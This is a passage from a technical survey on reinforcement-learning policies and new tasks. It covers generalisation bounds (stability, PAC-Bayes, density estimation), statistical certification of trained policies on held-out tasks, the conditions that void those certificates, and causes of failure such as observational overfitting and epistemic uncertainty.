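To make training stable, the paper adds a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the size of the policy's vector of action probabilities. This vector is shortest when all actions are equally likely, so the penalty pushes the policy towards randomness. Near the optimum of the penalised objective, moving the policy a distance $x$ lowers the objective by at least an amount proportional to $\lambda x^2$. Removing one of the $N$ tasks can offset this loss by at most an amount proportional to $x/N$, so the optimum moves by no more than a constant times $1/(\lambda N)$. In supervised learning the quadratic bound usually follows from convexity. The expected return is not a convex function of the policy, so the paper derives the bound from the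 speed at which a known policy-optimisation algorithm converges, which is its main technical achievement.

The price is a strong assumption. Under any one policy, no history may be more than $D$ times as probable in one task as in another. Otherwise a new task could lead the agent into situations that never occur in training, where no guarantee is possible. If $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step and $|A|$ the number of actions, the regret is then at most

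$$2\lambda T+\frac{2\kappa}{\lambda N}+\Big(\frac{4\kappa}{\lambda}+3C_{\max}T\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},\qquad \kappa=2D^2C_{\max}^2T^2|A|.$$

The constant $D$ can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The bound is weak even when $D=1$, which would make all the tasks identical. With 10 steps, two actions, costs between 0 and 1, and the best choice of $\lambda$, it takes about 40 million tasks for the bound to fall to half of the largest possible regret.

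If the family contains only finitely many tasks, Tamar and colleagues obtain a regret bound that doesn't depend on $D$, shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$ and doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps. This bound divides by the probability of the rarest task, which is zero for a continuous parameter such as pole mass. In their illustration, $\lambda=1$ and the bound is at least $2T$. Since regret can't exceed $C_{\max}T$, the bound is then informative only if the maximum cost per step, $C_{\max}$, is greater than 2.

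### Staying close to a prior

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a probability distribution over policies. The designer fixes a distribution $Q_0$, called the prior, before seeing any tasks. Training then produces a new distribution $Q$, and each use of the system draws a policy from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(Q)\ \ge\ \bar J(Q)-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

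The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)$ measures how far training has moved the distribution from $Q_0$ to $Q$, and is zero if they are the same. If $Q_0$ is uniform over a finite set and $Q$ puts all its probability on one policy, the divergence is $\ln|\Pi|$, which gives the finite-class bound except for a small extra term. For a network with random weights, the divergence depends on how far each weight moves compared with the noise in the prior. A weight that keeps its initial distribution adds nothing, so a network with millions of weights can still have a useful bound.

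In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) applied this idea to robots that must work in new environments or with new objects. Their method requires costs between 0 and 1 and the ability to run a policy in every training environment, but it does not assume smoothness. Their training algorithm maximises the right-hand side of the inequality. They then compute the guarantee from a tighter version of the inequality, which uses the fact that averages of rare failures vary little. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* derives a similar bound with larger constants, and its margin is about five times as wide at 1,000 tasks and zero divergence.

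In the simplest experiment, a simulated ground vehicle crossed a field of 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, using a depth sensor to steer. The algorithm chose a distribution over 50 steering policies. Each guarantee holds with probability 0.99. The bottom row comes from 100,000 new fields.

| Training environments | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed maximum collision rate | 0.178 | 0.135 | 0.121 | 0.096 |
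| Collision rate in new environments | 0.087 | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 environments improved the guarantee by 8.2 percentage points, but improved the vehicle's driving by only 0.4 percentage points. The policy was already about as good as it would get after 100 environments, so the additional ones mostly just strengthened the guarantee.

The guarantee also holds for neural networks, though it is looser. A robot arm learned to grasp objects from depth images, using a fixed image-recognition network followed by three trainable layers. After training on 2,000 objects, it had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% and succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the divergence penalty succeeded on about 78%, so in this case the penalty improved performance as well as providing the guarantee.

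The guarantee covers only environments drawn from the training distribution. Majumdar and colleagues trained a policy for a small drone on 1,000 simulated environments and obtained a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, but 20 flights are too few to confirm the figure, since 18 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. They also derive a version of the guarantee that holds for every test distribution within a stated divergence of the training distribution. In a simulation where the test obstacles were larger on average than in training, 5,000 training environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 80.3%, and the measured rate was about 91.8%.

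A more recent variant replaces the distance from the prior with a measure of curvature. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected loss exceeds a slightly enlarged training loss by at most about $\sqrt{C\mathcal H/n}$. Here $C$ is the largest possible loss, and $\mathcal H$ uses the Hessian, the loss's matrix of second derivatives, to measure how sharply the loss curves upwards around the trained weights. In a flat region, adding noise to the weights changes the loss little, so $Q$ can be broad and the divergence small.

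They measured the trace of the Hessian and the gap between training and test loss on Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, and on a simpler control problem. Their curves for the two quantities follow similar trends during training, and they describe the quantities as comparable in scale. On Meta-World, the loss gap was very small for one task, peaked when they trained on three tasks together, and shrank again as they added more. On the control problem, it shrank steadily as they trained on more tasks together.

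This evidence is only loosely connected to the gap between sampled and unseen tasks. The $n$ in the theorem counts independent data samples, not tasks, and steps from the same episode are not independent. The loss is the one the policy-gradient algorithm minimises, and it can change without a matching change in return. The curvature is computed from the test loss, so it requires the data that a guarantee is meant to replace. The resemblance between the curves suggests that curvature may be a useful warning sign, but a designer cannot use it to bound how much performance could drop on a new task.

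### How many numbers describe a task

None of the bounds above contains the number of quantities in $\theta$, but this number matters if the designer uses the sampled tasks to learn the task distribution. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) proposes doing this with kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on each sampled parameter and adds up the bumps to obtain an estimate $\hat f$ of the distribution. The policy then trains on tasks drawn from $\hat f$. With 25 sampled cart-poles, for example, it would also train on poles slightly longer or heavier than those in the sample.

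Costs are bounded, so a policy that is optimal for $\hat f$ loses at most $2C_{\max}T$ times the total difference between $\hat f$ and $f$. If the densities at nearby parameters differ by at most a constant times their distance to the power $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ no greater than 1, the regret is at most

$$2C_{\max}T\,|\Theta|\,C_d\Big(\frac{\ln N}{N}\Big)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

with probability at least $1-1/N$. Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $|\Theta|$ is the volume of the parameter space, and $C_d$ is a constant that depends on $d$ and on $f$. The regret bound grows only linearly with the number of steps, whereas the earlier bound by Tamar and colleagues can grow exponentially. But more parameters slow its decline severely. For the smoothest case, $\alpha=1$, the last factor is:

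| Parameters | N = 25 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Halving this factor takes roughly 8 times as many tasks with one parameter and about 4,000 times as many with ten. The constants are also large, so for a single parameter between 0 and 1 with a triangular density, the full bound drops below the largest possible regret only at about 12 million tasks. The smoothness condition, as stated, excludes a uniform distribution, whose density jumps at the edges of the range.

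The dimension $d$ that matters is the number of directions in which tasks actually vary. In an example from Rimon and colleagues, an agent must find a goal somewhere on a semicircle. The goal has two coordinates, but one angle determines it. In a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 2 possible costs, $d$ is 240 if all entries of the transition and cost tables are free to vary. When a family has many parameters but varies mainly along a few directions, Rimon and colleagues first reduce the dimension with principal component analysis, so that the exponential dependence is on the smaller number. They report that the same smoothing, applied to the internal task representation of an existing algorithm, improved its performance on unseen tasks.

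### Similar, easy tasks that are hard together

A small generalisation gap doesn't help if training can't find a good policy. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies how many simulator queries it takes to find one, where each query specifies a state and an action and returns the reward and the next state. In the paper's strongest model, sampling a task doesn't add to this count, so the result concerns the number of queries the search needs rather than a shortage of tasks.

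Under a condition called Weak Proximity, all tasks have the same states and actions, the reward for any action differs between tasks by at most $\xi_r$, the transition probabilities differ by at most $\xi_{tr}$, and one policy is nearly optimal from the starting state in every task. With $H$ steps and total rewards of at most 1, a policy's return differs between two tasks by at most $H(\xi_r+\xi_{tr})$. So if $\xi_r$ and $\xi_{tr}$ are far smaller than $1/H$, a designer can solve one task and use the solution everywhere. The theorem shows what can happen when they are of order $1/H$.

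The construction is a binary tree in which each action chooses a branch. For $H=100$, the tree has divided into $2^{49}$ subtrees, about $5.6\times10^{14}$, halfway down. The path to one hidden leaf gives a reward of 0.034 on each of its last 29 or so steps, for a total of 1, in every task. Each of the other subtrees also has one path with a total reward of 1, but that path leads to a different leaf in each task.

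A learner can easily solve any single task. It picks a subtree at random, searches about two million states at a level some 20 steps further down, finds the one that gives a reward, and follows the rewards to the end. But this path is almost certainly a decoy, with an average return of at most 0.02 over all the tasks. The path to the hidden leaf has an average return of 1, but the learner can't identify its subtree without searching inside it. Malik and colleagues state that the search takes of order $2^H$ queries. The construction supports only about $2^{H/2}$, because a learner that knows where one decoy begins can check the same position in every other subtree. Either number of queries is infeasible for long episodes. They prove a similar result for tasks with identical rewards and slightly different transitions.

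The loss here comes from imperfect optimisation, the last of the three sources of shortfall in the previous section. Two sampled tasks are enough to recognise the right policy, because any path that gives the full reward in two different tasks must lead to the hidden leaf. Sampling more tasks would therefore not reduce the loss.

Strong Proximity makes the problem tractable again by requiring one policy to be nearly optimal from every state, not just from the start. The tree violates this condition because the best action inside a decoy subtree changes from task to task. When the condition holds and all tasks have the same deterministic transitions, a simple algorithm works. At each step, it tries every action in many sampled tasks, estimates the best return still achievable after each action, and keeps the action with the highest average. Under Strong Proximity, this average is a realistic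 target because a single policy comes close to all of these best returns. In the tree, the best achievable return is 1 in every subtree of every task, so the averages are equal and don't identify the one subtree where a single policy succeeds in all tasks.

The number of queries is polynomial but large. For 100 steps, two actions, an accuracy of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem prescribes about 9 million sampled tasks at each step. Malik and colleagues describe the deterministic setting as very restrictive in practice. The rewards, however, may differ between tasks by any amount.

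### Which bounds are informative at realistic N

Only the finite-class and PAC-Bayes bounds, among those that apply to a trained policy, give usable numbers for the sample sizes in this literature, which run from a few dozen tasks to some tens of thousands. For a given margin, the PAC-Bayes bound limits how far training may move the distribution over policies. With $\delta=0.05$ and a margin of 0.1 in the formula above, the divergence can be at most about 30 with 2,000 tasks and about 290 with 15,000.

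With 25 tasks, the margin is 0.33 even when the divergence is zero. The tighter version of the bound helps when failures are rare. If a distribution over policies succeeds on all 25 tasks and training has not moved it from the prior, the bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 19%. With a divergence of 10, this limit rises to 46%.

The Rademacher, stability and density-estimation bounds suggest that smoother policies, a penalty on certainty and fewer independent parameters help generalisation, but the bounds' constants make them uninformative at these sample sizes. A designer with a large network and no good prior will usually get a tighter bound by setting aside fresh tasks for testing. With 1,000 such tasks, the margin is 0.043 for a policy fixed in advance.

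## How can a trained policy be tested for tasks it has not met?

The bounds in the previous section have to cover every policy that training might have chosen, so they grow with the size of the policy class. A test on new tasks avoids this if the designer freezes the policy before drawing $n$ test tasks from $f$. Training can't have fitted the policy to these tasks, so the results are $n$ independent draws of $J_\theta(\pi)$ for a single policy, and neither the number of weights in the network nor the training method affects the calculation. These $n$ tasks can't also be used for training, which is a drawback when each task is a hand-built level or a real machine.

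The usual certificate concerns the share of tasks on which the policy reaches a required return $B$:

$$S(B)=\Pr_{\theta\sim f}\big[J_\theta(\pi)\ge B\big].$$

Schnitzer and colleagues call this the policy's safety at level $B$, and the failure rate is $r=1-S(B)$. If returns are never negative, the population objective is at least $B\cdot S(B)$, so a certificate for $S(B)$ also gives a lower bound on that objective. For example, a policy that reaches 0.9 on 95% of tasks has an average return of at least 0.855.

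### If the return on each task is known

For the agent that may slip on its way to a goal, an evaluator who knows the slip probability $p$ can compute the return exactly, as $(1-p)^5$. If a policy fails on a fraction $r$ of all tasks, it passes all $n$ held-out tasks with probability $(1-r)^n$. For any $r$ above $\varepsilon$, this is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting $(1-\varepsilon)^n=\delta$ gives

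$$\varepsilon = 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

If the policy reaches $B$ on all $n$ tasks, then with confidence $1-\delta$ its probability of failing a new task is at most $1-\delta^{1/n}$. At $\delta=0.01$, this bound is 8.8% for 50 tasks and 1.8% for 250. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 459 tasks without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 4,600.

If $k$ of the tasks fall short of $B$, the limit is the solution of

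$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures when the true rate is $\varepsilon$. Five failures in 250 tasks give an upper limit of 5.2% on the true failure rate, called the Clopper–Pearson bound.

Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms that give probabilistic guarantees for tasks outside the training set and let the user define what counts as safe. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that this work assumes the expected return on each sampled task is known exactly. In most applications, an evaluator can only estimate it from rollouts.

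### If the return has to be estimated

Schnitzer and colleagues account for both sources of error, the limited number of tasks and the limited number of rollouts on each. For each held-out task, they first compute a lower confidence bound $\tilde J_i$ from $m$ independent rollouts. The probability that this bound is too high is at most $\beta$, which the evaluator fixes in advance.

The choice of bound depends on the kind of return. For success or failure, the Clopper–Pearson bound applies again, this time to rollouts. With 590 successes in 1,000 rollouts and $\beta=10^{-4}$, it gives 0.53. For returns between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts $(b-a)\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2m)}$ from the sample mean, however little the returns vary. The empirical Bernstein bound takes the sample standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ into account. With $L=\ln(2/\beta)$, its margin is

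$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{2L/m}+\frac{7L}{3}\cdot\frac{b-a}{m-1}.$$

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1,000 and have a standard deviation of 20. With 1,000 rollouts, Hoeffding's margin is 68 and Bernstein's is 26. With 100 rollouts, the margins are 215 and 242. Bernstein's is now larger because its second term doesn't depend on the variance and is large for small samples.

The evaluator then counts the lower bounds below $B$. This count, $k(B)$, includes tasks on which the policy reaches $B$ but the evaluator ran too few rollouts to show it.

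The other $n-k(B)$ tasks appear to pass, but some of their lower bounds may be wrong. Requiring all of them to be right is too strict. With 250 tasks and $\beta=10^{-4}$, the probability that every bound is right may be as low as 97.5%, which is not enough for a guarantee at 99%. The theorem therefore requires only that at least $K$ of them are right, and treats the rest as possible failures. Let $q_K$ be the probability that at least $K$ of these $n-k(B)$ bounds are right, if each is right independently with probability $1-\beta$. Write $F_k(\varepsilon)$ for the binomial sum in the equation for known returns. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the failure rate then solves

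$$F_{n-K}(\varepsilon)=q_K-\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{n+1}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the part of the error budget left for the sampling of tasks. On the left-hand side, $n-K$ tasks count as failures. Dividing by $n+1$ corrects for trying every value of $K$ and keeping the one with the smallest $\varepsilon$. Solving the equation takes a few milliseconds.

Even if no lower bound falls below $B$, the limit is well above the one for known returns. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=10^{-4}$:

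| Held-out tasks, all passing | Limit on failure rate, returns known | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 11.8% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| 250 | 1.8% | 5.9% |

Most of this difference is avoidable, because the theorem's certificate is valid but looser than the data allow. If the policy's true return on a task is below $B$, the lower bound for that task is also below $B$, except with probability at most $\beta$. Each held-out task therefore adds to the count $k(B)$ with probability at least $(1-\beta)r$. If $u$ is the solution of the equation for known returns with $k=k(B)$, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the failure rate $r$ is at most $u/(1-\beta)$. This bound does not involve $K$ or division by $n+1$, and for $\beta=10^{-4}$ it reproduces the middle column of the table to the precision shown.

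The shorter argument also permits a much larger $\beta$. At $\beta=0.05$ the final limit rises by only about 5% of its value, while the per-task bounds become less pessimistic and fewer of them fall below $B$. The slipping agent shows the effect. Take $p$ uniform between 0 and 0.4, as before, and require a success probability of at least 0.1. The agent meets this on 92% of tasks. With 250 held-out tasks and 1,000 rollouts on each, a typical sample gives:

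| Method | Tasks counted as failures | Certified share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Returns known exactly | 19 | 88% |
| Theorem, $\beta=10^{-4}$ | 45 | 70% |
| Direct count, $\beta=10^{-4}$ | 45 | 76% |
| Direct count, $\beta=0.05$ | 32 | 80% |

Many tasks in this example have returns close to the threshold $B$, so small errors in the estimates change which side of $B$ many tasks are judged to fall on. Schnitzer and colleagues ran their own version, also with 250 tasks and 1,000 rollouts each, but drew $p$ from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Their certified curve lies below the true one at every threshold and follows its shape.

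### Certificates for trained policies

Schnitzer and colleagues then tested the method on four environments, with $\beta=10^{-4}$ and $\delta=0.01$. In BridgeWorld, an agent reaches its goal by crossing one of two slippery bridges. The probability of slipping is between 0.2 and 0.3 on the left bridge and between 0 and 0.2 on the right, and the exact values define the task. They compared two fixed policies, one for each bridge, on 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each. The certified safety was correctly higher for the right-bridge policy.

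Cheetah and Walker are simulated running and walking robots. Each task multiplies the robot's mass and size by factors between about 0.37 and 2.7, and the policy receives both factors as inputs. In Zones, each task is a logical formula that states the order in which a robot with a lidar sensor must visit coloured areas while avoiding others. In one example, the robot must reach a purple area while avoiding green and yellow ones, and then a green area while avoiding blue ones. The task parameter here is a specification rather than physical constants, but the certificate works in the same way because it uses only the rollouts.

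For these three environments they tried 50 tasks with 100 rollouts each, 100 with 300, and 200 with 1,000. They also estimated the true safety curves from 10 million trajectories per environment. Averaged over ten repetitions, the certificates stayed below these curves in every case. They came closest at thresholds that nearly all tasks meet, which is where a safety certificate is useful. But as the table above shows, this theorem can't certify more than about 80% with 50 tasks, however well the policy does.

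More rollouts raise the per-task bounds, so the certified curve shifts towards higher thresholds. More tasks raise the highest safety the method can certify. A value of $\beta$ near $\delta/n$ gave close to the best results in the experiments. Among the bounds for real-valued returns, empirical Bernstein was usually the tightest with many rollouts. With few rollouts, the tightest was often a bound based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of returns can be from the true one.

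### Modelling each environment instead

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, certifies policies by a more elaborate method. The method estimates each held-out environment's transition probabilities from its trajectories and puts a confidence interval around each one. It then computes the policy's return under the worst probabilities the intervals allow, which gives a lower bound on the true return. The same kind of binomial argument extends this bound to new environments.

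One study divided 600 sampled environments equally into a training set and a verification set. In one of its benchmarks, a drone has to reach a target in changing weather without hitting obstacles. The certificate gave at most a 2.7% chance that the policy's success probability would be below 0.71 in a new environment. In 1,000 fresh environments, the success probability was below 0.71 in 0.3% of them.

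In that test, the threshold was the worst value in the verification set. An evaluator can also discard the worst few environments and certify a higher return at a higher risk. For the drone, discarding five environments raised the limit on the risk to 5.2%, against a measured 2.3%, and discarding ten raised it to 7.5%, against a measured 5.7%. The gap between the limit and the measured rate shrinks because ten failures give a better estimate of the rate than none.

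The certificates from this route loosen as the model grows. The drone's environment has 4,096 states and 86,912 transitions, and the intervals for all the transitions must hold at once. If each transition needs its own estimate, the intervals have to be about 1.6 times as wide as for a single transition at the same overall confidence. The calculation then assumes the worst value for every transition at once. When Schnitzer and colleagues compared the two methods on BridgeWorld with equal data, the rollout-based certificates were tighter. On a larger grid, the interval-based certificates became much more conservative, while the rollout-based ones stayed about as close to the true curve as before.

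Interval models do have one advantage, which is that they model the transitions and so let the evaluator directly compute the long-run value for a task without a time limit. A rollout of such a task shows only the beginning of an episode, so the rollout method needs a performance measure that can't fall as the episode continues, such as a discounted sum of non-negative rewards.

### A new task or a single new episode

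All these certificates concern the policy's expected return on a new task, which is its average over random variation between episodes. Someone who will run the policy only once on each task may care more about the outcome of that one episode.

Suppose one policy succeeds in 90% of episodes on every task, and another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest. Both fail in 10% of new episodes. If the required success rate is 0.85, the first policy meets it on every task and the second on 90% of them. If the required rate is 0.95, the first meets it on no task and the second still meets it on 90%. If each warehouse is a separate task, a robot that uses the second policy and spends years in one warehouse has a one-in-ten chance of always failing there, which the failure rate over episodes doesn't show.

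Certifying a single episode is simpler. The evaluator draws a task, runs one episode, records success or failure, and repeats. The Clopper–Pearson bound then applies to the results without any per-task estimates. Because tasks vary, several episodes on the same task are not independent samples, but an episode-level guarantee can still use them if the evaluator averages their returns. These averages are independent across tasks, with the same mean as a single episode's return and less variance, so a Bernstein bound on them can use every rollout. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that an episode-level guarantee can use only one rollout per task, which is true if the evaluator counts individual episodes instead.

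*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the episode-level method to policies that a customer buys as a sealed program. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a limit on safety violations, so ending episodes early can't make a policy look safe. The test resets the simulator to an independent random state before each episode, because the bound on the failure rate assumes independent trials. In one test, a policy trained to limit violations controlled a simulated car for 10,000 episodes. It failed in 4.6% of them, and the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%.

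They also bounded the car's mean reward with Hoeffding's inequality, but this bound was far less useful. The observed mean was about 23, while the lower bound on the mean was −286. The margin grows with the range of possible rewards, and it was still more than 300 after 10,000 episodes. A success criterion avoids this problem because its values range only from 0 to 1.

### What voids the certificate

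The calculations are valid only if the held-out tasks played no part in choosing the policy. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, tests them all on the same 50 tasks, and keeps one that passes all 50. A policy with a true failure rate of 8.8% has a 1% chance of passing every task. If all 20 policies have this failure rate and their results are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one passes. The team would then report 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 8.8%, but limits obtained this way hold much less than 99% of the time. Using the test tasks to tune the learning rate or decide when to stop training causes the same problem and is harder to notice.

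Dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidate policies, known as a Bonferroni correction, restores the guarantee. With 50 tasks, the limit rises from 8.8% to 14.1% for 20 policies and to 20.6% for 1,000. The alternative is to choose the policy on one set of tasks and certify it on another. Training the policy further after the test requires a new certificate, because the test applied to the old weights.

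The same correction applies when an evaluator tests one policy under many conditions and needs all the results to hold at once. GS and colleagues tested the car under 12 combinations of delay and noise and required a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. Without delay or noise, the policy's bound was 5.1%, just above this limit. If they had tested only that condition, the same 460 failures would have given a passing bound of 4.9%. Similarly, the theorem of Schnitzer and colleagues holds for a threshold $B$ fixed in advance, so an evaluator can't compute the whole certified curve, choose its most favourable point and still claim the full confidence.

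The certificate also no longer holds when the task distribution shifts. When GS and colleagues changed the layout of the car's course, the same policy's failure rate rose from 4.6% to 18.9% on layouts they called mild and 15.8% on those they called hard. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) reports a similar problem for robot policies with a calibrated 5% limit on violations. The median violation rate stayed below 5% with a different set of objects and with a different suite of tasks, but it reached 5.4% when a noise parameter rose to 0.21, slightly above the calibrated range, and 11.2% at 0.30.

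Schnitzer and colleagues leave such shifts to future work, but a simple version of the guarantee still holds if the size of the shift has a known limit. Suppose the probability of any set of tasks is at most $\eta$ higher in use than in testing. Then the failure rate can rise by at most $\eta$, so with $\eta=0.05$ a limit of 2.3% becomes 7.3%. However, $\eta$ cannot be estimated from the test tasks and has to come from data on the tasks met in use.

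*BOKBO* recommends calibrating over a somewhat wider range than the policy will encounter, for example noise from 0.05 to 0.20 when the expected range is 0.05 to 0.15. This protects against values just outside the expected range, but the certified limit then applies to an average that includes conditions that may never occur, so the failure rate in the conditions that do occur can exceed it. If the noise is uniform over both ranges, the narrower range makes up two thirds of the wider one, so the failure rate in use can be up to 1.5 times the certified limit.

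## Why can a policy that masters every sampled task fail on a new one?

A certificate bounds how often a policy will fail on new tasks, but it doesn't show why the policy fails. Failures can have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, sampling more tasks makes them harder to memorise, but it doesn't help a policy that can't tell which task it is in.

### Memorising the training tasks

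In the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, an agent earns reward by moving its character to the right. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen and background objects such as clouds. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points of reward. The levels play out the same way every time, so an agent can work out its next move from the timer alone.

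When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the mean test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Both networks still scored far below 5,000 on new levels, so the scoreboard probably accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

They call this failure observational overfitting, and model it by splitting what the agent sees into two parts:

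$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

The function $f$ extracts features that mean the same in every task, such as the positions of enemies. The function $g_\theta$ produces incidental features that change from task to task, such as textures, and $h$ combines the two into an image. The task parameter affects only $g_\theta$. A policy that ignores the incidental features therefore earns the same return on every task, so its generalisation gap is zero.

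A linear version of the model shows why training doesn't find that policy on its own. The state $s$ is a list of 100 numbers, and the best action is $Ps$ for some fixed matrix $P$. The agent observes $W_c s$, which encodes the state in the same way in every level, and $W_\theta s$, a list of 1,000 numbers that encodes it differently in each level. Either part is enough to recover the state. On a single training level, the policy

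$$a = \alpha\, P\,W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha)\, P\,W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s)$$

is therefore optimal for every value of $\alpha$. On a new level the second term decodes the state with the wrong matrix, and the result is an almost random vector about a third as long as $s$. Only $\alpha=1$ generalises.

In the one-step version of this problem, gradient descent from zero weights finds the smallest-weight solution, $\alpha=\tfrac12$. With $N$ levels whose encodings barely overlap, the same calculation gives $\alpha = N/(N+1)$. Memorising accounts for a smaller share of the policy as $N$ grows because every level strengthens the weights on the shared features, while the weights on one level's incidental features help only on that level. Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from random initial weights always leaves some gap in the one-step problem. In simulations of the full problem,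 the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of incidental inputs.

A policy can also absorb level-specific cues that it doesn't need for choosing actions. Many policy-gradient algorithms train a value function, which predicts the return still to come from the current state, and use it to compute the advantage. Agents that learn from images usually compute the policy and the value with one network. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two levels of the game Ninja that open with the same situation, where the best move is to go right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and it receives a reward of 10 at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening position is worth 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. The visible differences between the levels,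 such as a black or a blue background, don't affect the best move, but the network can predict both values correctly only by associating each background with the length of its level. The policy then has to choose actions using features built to make that association.

Raileanu and Fergus trained an agent on 200 levels, and its predicted values rose almost linearly during an episode, as the true values do, even though it couldn't see how far away the goal was. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise this way, and that agent did better on new levels. Across six training sets of 200 to 10,000 levels, agents with less accurate value predictions had higher test scores. This correlation alone is weak evidence that memorising values hurts generalisation, because adding levels both makes values harder to memorise and improves the policy for other reasons.

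Their ablation is more convincing. They trained the value function in a separate network and had the policy network predict advantages, which vary less with the length of the level than values do. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with randomly generated levels, the average score was 62% higher than PPO's in testing and 31% higher in training. When they had a single network predict both values and advantages, the policy generalised less well than with separate networks.

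### Committing to a guess on an unfamiliar task

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so an algorithm that maximises return in the training zoos favours the map. If the robot then misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would have done better to look through the windows.

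The map contains all the information the robot needs, so no zoo is partially observed in the usual sense. There is still uncertainty because many ways of reading maps fit the limited training set but give different results on new maps.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this by turning image classification into a game. The agent sees one picture of a piece of clothing per episode and guesses which of ten labels fits it. It loses a point for each wrong guess, and the episode ends when it is right or has made 20 guesses. The researchers trained a policy on 10,000 images with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. On a new image, the policy either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess 20 times. Two variants matched it in training and did better on new images. One switched to random labels after a wrong first guess, and the other tried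 the labels from most to least likely.

A small calculation shows how much the repeated guess costs. Suppose that, given the training images, a new picture has label A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1. A policy without memory guesses label $y$ with the same probability $\pi_y$ at every step, so if $y$ is correct, it makes $1/\pi_y-1$ wrong guesses on average. Its expected number of wrong guesses is

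$$\sum_y p_y\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_y}-1\Big),$$

and the minimum, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, has $\pi_y$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. Here the policy should guess A, B and C with probabilities 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

| Strategy on the new picture | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess A (limit of 20 guesses) | 6.0 |
| Guess at random each time | 2.0 |
| Square-root rule | 1.6 |
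| Guess A, then at random | 0.9 |
| Guess A, then B, then C | 0.4 |

The policy that always guesses A is right on the first try 70% of the time but does worse than random guessing over the whole episode. The best policy without memory has to randomise its guesses, and it does so by the square-root rule. The best policy overall remembers its past guesses, because each wrong guess rules out a label.

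The general argument starts from a probability distribution over all the environments that fit the training data. Each test episode then amounts to running the policy in one environment drawn from this distribution, without revealing which one. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. They prove that if the distribution is right, a policy's expected return on test episodes equals its return in this POMDP. The best policy may have to randomise or use its history, even when it observes the whole state, including the task parameter. The section on the two averages showed the same for blind policies on tasks with different dynamics.

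Ghosh and colleagues construct a case in which a policy is optimal with probability 95% but does worse on average than choosing actions at random, because it loses more than 19 times as much in the remaining 5% of cases as it gains elsewhere. In another example, two environments are equally likely. One action gives a reward of 1 per step in the first environment and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third gives 0 in both. The best policy without memory always takes the third action, even though it isn't optimal in either environment. An agent with memory can try one of the first two actions once, for an average reward of −0.5, and then keep taking whichever action gives 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected return is 8.5, compared with 0 for the policy without memory.

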